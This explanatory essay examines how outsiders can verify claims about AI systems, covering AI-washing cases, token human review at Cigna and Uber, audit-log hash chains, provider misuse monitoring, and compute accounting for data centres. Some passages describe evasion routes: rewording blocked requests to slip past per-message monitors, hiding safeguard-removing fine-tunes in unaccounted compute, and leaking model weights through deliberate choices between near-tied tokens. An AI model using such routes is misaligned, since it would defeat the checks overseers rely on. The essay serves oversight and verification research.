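Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, reported a misleading number to investors. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto said its product completed more than 95% of orders without "intervention", but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff. In the first version of Presto's own system, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

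Suppose a restaurant takes 1,000 orders, its staff step in on 50 of them, and remote workers type in all 1,000. The "non-intervention" rate is 95% and the automation rate is zero. Both figures are correct, so a verifier who audited only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. One Presto executive warned colleagues in January 2023 that the company was citing 95% to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, taking the company's poor finances into account.

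Rumours about hidden workers can be wrong too. Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make app development largely automatic, collapsed in May 2025. Social media posts then claimed that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be its AI. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that the company relied mostly on human developers, but former employees told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that the 700-engineer story was false. They said the company openly employed developers to build customers' apps and had a separate team building AI tools. Payroll records alone therefore can't show that a company passes off its engineers' work as AI.

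Amazon disputes a similar account of Just Walk Out, its camera and sensor system that lets shoppers skip the checkout. The Information reported in 2024 that about 1,000 people in India worked on the system, and that in 2022 they had to review around 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system and confirmed only a small minority of purchases. Both sides may be describing the same workers but counting different things as a review. Knowing what share of receipts a person checked or changed before Amazon charged the customer would settle the dispute.

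| Company | What it claimed | What others found or reported | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | 93% to 97% of orders automated (2020) | Virtually none | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| Presto, own system | Over 95% of orders without "intervention" | People entered every order, later about 70% | Settled without admitting or denying |
| Builder.ai | Over 80% of an app built in about an hour | Mostly human developers; no reliable rate | Called its AI "human-assisted" |
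| Amazon Just Walk Out | Shopping without a checkout | People reviewed about 70% of sales in 2022 | Only a small minority |

In some newer cases, regulators allege that the advertised technology didn't exist. *SEC sues Texas man over alleged $12.3 million AI crypto scheme* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that the SEC sued Nathan Fuller in May 2026 over AI trading bots he had promised to about 150 investors. *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges* (Lustigman and Greenbaum, 2026) describes an FTC case against Cox Media Group and two marketing agencies. The companies had sold advertisers a service that supposedly listened to people's conversations through their devices. The FTC said the service didn't listen to conversations, and the companies paid nearly $1 million to settle.

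### When the law requires a person

Companies have the opposite incentive when the law restricts automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or dismissing a worker would usually qualify. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented. A company can also avoid the article by having an employee make the final decision, so whether the article applies depends largely on what that employee actually does.

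Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement in a decision has to be meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the computer's result doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the bank could say a person had decided. To find out whether a lender draws strongly on a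 score, someone has to check how often it lends to people with bad scores.

Courts in Amsterdam relied on more ordinary evidence in two cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had dismissed several drivers for alleged fraud. It said that specialists in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and that two of them had to agree before a driver lost access to the app. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not in April 2023, because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. The appeal court concluded that the human role was little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the courts found that software had deducted money from drivers' earnings without human involvement, and ordered the company to explain how.

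The appeal court expected Uber to prove that its review was real. The drivers could not see what happened in the office in Kraków, so they would almost certainly have lost if they had carried the burden of proof.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known evidence of token review comes from American health insurance. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. Over two months in 2022, its doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to

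300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours.

One doctor working full time could have done all of it in two and a half weeks. If each claim had taken five minutes, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

PXDX was a simple system that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests Cigna considered appropriate for it and flagged mismatches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that "we literally click and submit" and that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Alan Muney, who had helped create the system, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and said that requiring them to do so would be an "administrative hassle".

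The conclusion about review hardly changes if the doctors divided their time unevenly. If they had spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred and no time on the rest, the average would still be 1.2 seconds, and nobody would have looked at 99% of the claims. The average also doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since a simple list can give the right answer about a routine test. In one case, Cigna wrongly refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, who is a doctor himself. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overruled both Cigna doctors seven months after the test.

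Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to answer further questions, including detailed ones about the figures. Cigna could have rebutted the report fairly easily by showing how long its doctors had the patients' files open.

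Two Cigna members sued in California that July. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) says the case raises the question of whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that state law requires, or only a person can.

### Which evidence can settle the question

Staffing records help check both types of claim because they show the most work people could have done. Suppose a shopping app processes 31,000 orders a day and each of its contractors can place about 100 a day. With 300 contractors, people could be handling nearly all of the orders. With only three, they can't be handling more than about 1%. But the records have to cover outside agencies as well as employees, and a company that wants to hide its workers is unlikely to hand over a complete list.

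Outsiders can measure response times. A customer could send an app 500 orders at once. Software can usually process them in parallel, while in a call centre a queue will form. A very fast answer is good evidence of a machine. In a lawsuit over Workday's hiring software, a federal judge in California noted in 2024 that the plaintiff, Derek Mobley, had received a rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of a person, because servers can be overloaded and a company can easily program its software to hold refusals until office hours.

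The override rate is the share of a machine's recommendations that the human reviewer changes. A low rate may mean that nobody is really reviewing them, or that the machine is nearly always right. To find out which, an auditor needs to know how often the machine is wrong. Say a lender's software recommends 10,000 refusals and staff overturn 20 of them, or 0.2%. An independent expert re-examines a random sample of the recommendations and finds that 10% of the sample were mistakes. The software therefore made about 1,000 mistakes, and the staff caught at most about 2% of them.

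Successful appeals are a poor substitute for this check because most people don't appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would contest a PXDX denial.

An auditor can also plant test cases, such as ten applications for which the software's recommendation is obviously wrong. A reviewer who normally catches half of such errors would miss all ten about one time in 1,000. The reviewers must not know which cases are tests, or the company can do what Nate allegedly did with its VIP list. Written reasons used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had read a file, but a reviewer can now ask a language model to write them.

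Outsiders can measure how long a system takes to answer, but they generally need the company's cooperation, a court order or a leak to get any other evidence. Some laws require companies to keep logs that could show whether a person or a machine did the work. The amount of automation also changes quickly, as it did at Presto, so a claim that was false when a company made it may be true by the time anyone checks.

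### New York's law on hiring software

In New York City, employers themselves judge how much a machine contributes to their decisions. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote must pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. But the city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The law may therefore apply to only one of two employers that use identical software, because of how each describes its recruiters' work.

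For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required audits and notices as job applicants might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent their notices by email or put their audits where the students didn't find them. Many had apparently decided that the law did not cover them. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that it didn't apply. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the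 rest were required to.

The audits that employers did publish were also suspiciously favourable. They report impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, and American regulators have long treated anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in interviews that many of the tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding a bad result can be sensible for an employer, because the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in a much more expensive discrimination lawsuit.

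More audits appeared later. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 by November 2024 and describes extensive difficulty in locating them. The city keeps no central register, so nobody knows what share of the total that is.

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. Enforcement relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know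 that software has screened them have no reason to complain. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

City agencies don't report their own use of AI clearly either, according to a follow-up audit covered by Smart Cities Dive, and there is still no agreement on what counts as AI.

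The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software where appropriate. Interviews could help if inspectors talk to the recruiters as well as the lawyers. A demonstration will show what score the software gives an applicant, but whether the law applies depends on what the recruiter does with that score. To find that out, the department would need to see how many low-scoring applicants each employer interviewed.

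## Logs of use, and uses the provider cannot see

An employer could show how much its recruiters rely on a hiring score by keeping an audit trail, a record of who did what with a system, and when, that others can use to reconstruct events. For one job application, the trail might look like this:

| Time | Event | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Request | Recruiter 31 submits application 5507 |
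| 09:14:03 | Tool call | The model fetches the applicant's CV from a database |
| 09:14:09 | Output | Model X, version 4.2, gives a score of 38 out of 100 |
| 09:14:11 | Human action | Recruiter 31 clicks "reject" without opening the CV |

The recruiter took two seconds to act on the score and can hardly have considered anything else. A "tool" is other software that the model operates, such as a database or an email program. Logging tool calls matters more when models work for hours without supervision, because the final answer doesn't show which files the model opened or changed. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing harm caused by groups of AI agents, also includes fields for the random seed and a hash of the model, which would help a verifier who has the weights to rerun a step.

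### Chains, timestamps and trees

An ordinary log is a file that its owner can edit. If the applicant sues, the employer could change the time of the last entry to 09:34 and claim that the recruiter spent 20 minutes on the decision. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by giving each entry a hash that also covers the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, H(entryₙ)).

Changing entry 500 changes *h*₅₀₀ and therefore every hash after it. An auditor who wrote down the latest hash last week would find that it no longer matches the log.

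Without that note, the auditor would see nothing wrong, because the employer can recalculate the whole chain after an edit. Somebody outside the company therefore has to hold a hash from before the edit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes several ways to arrange this, including timestamping services that follow the RFC 3161 standard and services that link the hash to a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. A timestamping service signs the hash and the time without receiving the log entries. An employer that gets a timestamp every hour can still rewrite entries from the past hour undetected, but not earlier ones.

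Chains are clumsy when an auditor wants to check one old entry, because the proof needs a hash for every later entry. In a log of about a million entries, that could be more than 30 megabytes. A Merkle tree, the structure that lets a provider commit to a day's answers with one hash, makes the proof much smaller. Take a log with 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576, whose final hash the auditor already has:

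1. The employer hands over the entry and the hash of the entry next to it. The auditor hashes the entry, then hashes the two results together, which gives the hash of the pair.
2. The employer supplies the hash of the neighbouring pair, and the auditor combines the two pairs into a group of four.
3. Each further step doubles the size of the group. After 20 steps it covers the whole log, and the result should equal the final hash.

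The employer supplies one hash of 32 bytes at each step, so the proof takes

20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

A log of a billion entries would need only ten more hashes. The auditor also cannot read the other applicants' entries, which matters if the log contains personal data.

A dishonest company could still keep two logs and show one to its auditor and the other to its customers. The auditor and customers can catch this by comparing the final hashes of their logs, or by checking them against a single hash that the company publishes where everyone can see it.

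### Events that nobody entered

Hashes can show that a log's entries haven't been changed, but not that the log is complete. They still match if a recruiter pastes a CV into a chatbot on a personal phone and the employer's audit trail has no entry for it, or if an engineer turns off logging for one customer. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal these gaps, because the next recorded event takes the next number. An entry may also have been false when it was written, and a timestamp then proves only its age.

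A second party with its own records can fill some of these gaps. *AUDITA* builds on an older system, PeerReview, in which the computers in a network sign their messages and keep tamper-evident logs for witnesses to audit. A faulty machine can't deny a fault that the witnesses detect, and an honest one can always defend itself against a false accusation. An AI provider could do something similar by sending a signed receipt with every answer. The customer could then demand the 640-byte proof that the answer was in the log, and the provider would have to explain any failure to produce it. But the rejected applicant never receives an answer from the model, so the applicant has no receipt to check against the log.

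### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and for judging whether people can repay a loan, but usually not ordinary chatbots. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

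Article 19 requires the company that supplies the system to keep any of these logs that it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, requires something different.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

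Grepture, a software vendor with an obvious interest in the matter, advises companies to start logging now because they can't reconstruct records later. The advice is sound, but Europe's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. The outside review that overruled Cigna's doctors on a vitamin D test came seven months after the test. By then, a European company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could lawfully have deleted them.

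Article 12 also doesn't require tamper-evident logs. *AUDITA* mentions a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft would link agents' audit records in a hash chain and match them to the article's requirements, but it makes signing the records optional.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A more detailed log of how people use a system also reveals more about those people. When The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, they wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles for users. OpenAI's logs contained this information, along with a great many private conversations.

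In 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that OpenAI objected that the order made it abandon "long-standing privacy norms". District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection, suggesting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because it never had their data.

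The parties then disputed how many logs OpenAI should hand over. The Times first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it said would take about 12 weeks to anonymise (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI later resisted producing the whole sample. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. It also cited research on how anonymisation fails (OpenAI, 2025). The concern about anonymisation is reasonable, because removing the name from a chat doesn't help much if the user has described their job, town and illness.

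OpenAI proposed to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Wang refused, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein held that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy. The limit of 20 million, the removal of identifying details and a protective order all reduced the risk. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

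OpenAI's proposal had a serious flaw for a verifier. A search for the newspaper's name would miss a chat in which ChatGPT copied an article without naming the source, and the company under suspicion would be choosing the evidence. A verifier also needs the irrelevant chats to calculate how often copying happens. Still, a great many people who had no part in the dispute had to accept lawyers holding their conversations.

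### Logs that the provider's staff don't read

Providers also want logs to detect misuse, because some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. A monitor that examines each message separately and then deletes it could miss the pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began requiring 30-day log retention for its strongest models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Google Cloud also keeps logs of prompts and responses for up to 30 days when customers use other companies' models that it classes as "Advanced AI".

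Many businesses refused to use Anthropic's Fable 5 under its data retention terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions, so a rule meant to improve safety hindered outside testing.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is a scheme for storing traffic data in customers' own cloud accounts and sending them alerts about possible misuse. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems scan a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. Customers can choose separately whether to store the data themselves, hold the encryption keys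 and have fully automated review. Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases during autumn 2026 and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready.

This works well for a bank that worries about a rogue employee or a stolen account, but badly if the bank's management approves of the misuse, because the alert goes to the people responsible for the misuse. The customer also holds the only full record. A customer that wanted outsiders to believe its log could have the hash timestamped every day, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't require this.

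OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends the full alert to the customer and only its category and severity to OpenAI. But OpenAI's current documentation lets the company make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer after written notice. OpenAI then keeps the text encrypted on its own systems, and no human reviews it unless the law requires it. If OpenAI thinks it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead impose "Safety Retention", which lets its staff read conversations that its classifiers flag.

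*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes the main objection to both designs, which is that the monitor still has to read the text, so "our employees can't see it" does not mean "our systems can't see it". When the comparison appeared in August 2026, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

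### Published usage statistics

Most outsiders learn how people use AI from statistics that providers compile from their own logs. The first Anthropic Economic Index, in February 2025, reported that software development and writing made up nearly half of Claude's use. That September, OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

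Both companies had a language model read samples of conversations and sort them into categories, so that employees wouldn't have to. Anthropic matched the conversations to a US government list of work tasks and published tables of the totals, which anyone can use to recompute its percentages and charts. OpenAI compared its classifiers with human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so outsiders can repeat that test. But they can't draw a new sample, try a different classifier on the same private chats, or see what the companies left out. OpenAI's study excluded deleted chats and users who had opted out of training, and those people may well use ChatGPT for more sensitive things than everyone else.

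Classification errors can seriously distort the figures for rare uses. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about tracking a person without their knowledge, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. It would flag about 11 conversations in every 1,000, making the problem look 11 times as common as it is. With the same error rates, a category that makes up 30% of conversations would be measured at about 28%. So the headline figures on writing and programming are probably more reliable than any figure on a rare kind of misuse.

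Enforcement statistics are harder still to interpret. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The large total suggests that Anthropic enforces its rules, but one spammer can open thousands of accounts, and the figures don't show how much misuse Anthropic missed.

Lawyers for The New York Times are among the few outsiders who have obtained a large sample of raw ChatGPT logs. They could in principle check some of OpenAI's figures, but they got the logs under a protective order in a copyright case, so the public is unlikely to see the result.

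### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A provider may also have no log to consult, or may have promised not to open the one it has. In May 2025, after press reports that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology to harm civilians in Gaza, the company said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence of such use (Microsoft, 2025). The same statement acknowledged that Microsoft can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it couldn't see the Israeli defence ministry's work on other companies' clouds. Its review therefore couldn't rule out harmful use in either place.

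On 6 August, the Guardian reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms prohibit such use, and the company opened a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants.

In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services. The reviewers did not open any of the customer's files. They got information about how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and about its use of AI services, from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and emails.

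Business records can show that a customer stores an enormous amount of data, but not that the data are phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The records presumably existed in May too, but the reviewers had no specific allegation to compare them with. Journalists found the violation, as they did with Facebook and Cambridge Analytica.

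The surveillance may have continued after it was discovered. The Guardian later reported, in an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the Israeli military unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the newspaper's first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

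### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike Microsoft, which chose not to look at its customer's files, Anthropic had no way to see how the US Department of War (the Pentagon) used Claude. Since March 2025, the department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and it could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov calculated for them.

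In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that excluded it from supplying sensitive military systems.

The Pentagon holds that it alone decides how to use its tools, within the law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had said in a meeting that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

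Anthropic replies that the military makes military decisions and that the company has never tried to restrict a particular operation. It argues that it knows how its models fail and that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argues that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

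Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, then, Anthropic could not have checked whether it kept to them. It would have had to rely on the military's own oversight or on someone telling it what had happened. An Anthropic executive did ask a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael's memo listed the executive's question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat. If suppliers can lose contracts for asking such questions, few will ask them, even when they have no other way to find out.

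The department, for its part, feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. This claim was easier to check. Anthropic gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the department and cloud companies test each new version before using it. The government backed away from its argument about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. On 27 August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

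A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a separate case under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges upheld Anthropic's exclusion. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, which the department will eventually need, and that Anthropic's good intentions make no difference. Their point about future versions is fair, because tests on today's version can't establish how the next one will behave. In dissent, Judge Henderson objected that the law was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

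On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed similar rulings before. If the ruling stands, other suppliers will have a strong reason to accept "all lawful uses". An outsider with the right classified records could check whether the Pentagon had broken a ban on autonomous weapons. To check whether it had stayed within the law, the outsider would also need an agreed reading of laws that Anthropic says were never written for AI.

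## Accounting for all the computing power

An operator can omit an event from a log without leaving a trace, but it is harder to hide the computing power the event used, because a chip's capacity is limited. A verifier who knows how many chips a data centre has can add up the declared work, compare it with what the chips could have done, and ask about the difference. This method, called compute accounting, could in principle support claims that a log alone can't, such as "we trained no new model here last month".

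That claim holds only if the operator described its declared work truthfully, since it could otherwise disguise a secret training run as customer service. The verifier also has to establish that nothing undeclared ran, either in the known data centre or on chips hidden elsewhere. Baker and colleagues would apply their scheme only to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so it would not cover university labs or most companies.

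### One month in a data centre

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of their maximum. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

If trustworthy records cover 95% of this, about 5 × 10²³ operations remain unexplained. Some will have innocent causes, such as crashed jobs and maintenance tests. But the unexplained total is equivalent to 500 chips working all month, or the whole data centre working for a day and a half.

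As a rough rule, training a model takes six operations per weight for each token of text, and running it takes two. The operator could therefore have used the missing 5% to train a model with 8 billion weights from scratch on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ ≈ 5 × 10²³.

That is a small model, and training one of the largest would take far more computing power. Changing an existing model takes much less. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, so the remainder would cover more than 1,000 such runs, any of which might remove the safeguards from a model that had passed its safety tests. The operator could instead have used the remainder to generate about 3.6 trillion tokens with that model for an undeclared customer. Accounting that leaves a 5% gap may therefore be acceptable for enforcing a limit on giant training runs but useless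 for enforcing a ban on one particular use.

The assumed 40% utilization is a bigger problem than the missing 5%. If the chips reached 45%, they performed another 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations that the verifier's sum leaves out, more than twice the gap. An H100 also works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A dishonest operator can exploit this uncertainty, or exaggerate how much work a declared job needed. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a given job should run, and how much power it should draw, among the open research problems.

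### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers. A full version of each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so that a state that evades one still has to evade the others.

| Layer | What the verifier would use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips produce | One side may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
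| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus reruns of some work | Probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
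| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three layers need no new technology, and states could start using them with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The six layers are not fully independent, since nobody can attach a tap or a power meter to a data centre they don't know about.

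### Receipts signed by the chips

Today's attestation identifies the code a chip has loaded, but doesn't show how much work the chip then did. A workload receipt would add this information in a signed statement of the job's details, such as which model the chip trained and how many operations the job took.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe hardware that could issue such receipts. Their design would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could therefore record even jobs that the operator wants to hide. Guarantee processors in different machines could combine their records into one claim, for example that a model took less than a certain number of operations to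 train, without revealing the exact number. They could also show that nobody had trained a model above some threshold on a given set of chips, because the records would cover all of those chips' work.

Opening the enclosure would erase the key that signs the receipts. Owners could also choose a harsher setting in which opening the enclosure destroys the AI chip. If the enclosure worked, attackers couldn't reach the connection between the processor and its memory, which would stop the cheap interposer attacks that defeat current servers.

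Some parts of this exist, such as the signed reports that NVIDIA's chips produce. An enclosure that could resist a government with plenty of time and money is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

Rival states may never agree on a processor that both trust, since a hidden flaw added at the factory is extremely hard to find. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to do without one. They would put a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. It would work like this:

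1. Messages on the internet have headers with fields that the sender can fill in freely, such as port numbers, and an operator could hide information there. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers. Each side commits to a number of its own before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. The device holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between messages could also carry a code.
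3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data.
4. A passive splitter, an optical part that copies light without any computing, shows the operator exactly what the verifier receives. Other splitters let the verifier check the operator's parts of the device.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the work and reports whether the results match, without showing the data to the verifier.

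As with individual answers, a few thousand random checks would very probably expose an operator who had misreported just 0.1% of the records.

The device doesn't stop an operator from running a secret job. It tries to stop the results from leaving the building, which would make most secret jobs pointless. There is one large leak in the current design. Because of rounding, a verifier who reruns the job has to accept either of two nearly tied tokens, and a dishonest operator could choose between them deliberately to spell out a message. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens per second, that gives

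200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer and the chips never rest. Software that makes every rerun match exactly would close the leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software for one of its large models. An operator could also fake hardware failures as a signal, but only about 1,000 bits a day would get out that way. That is far too little for a model, though plenty for a short answer.

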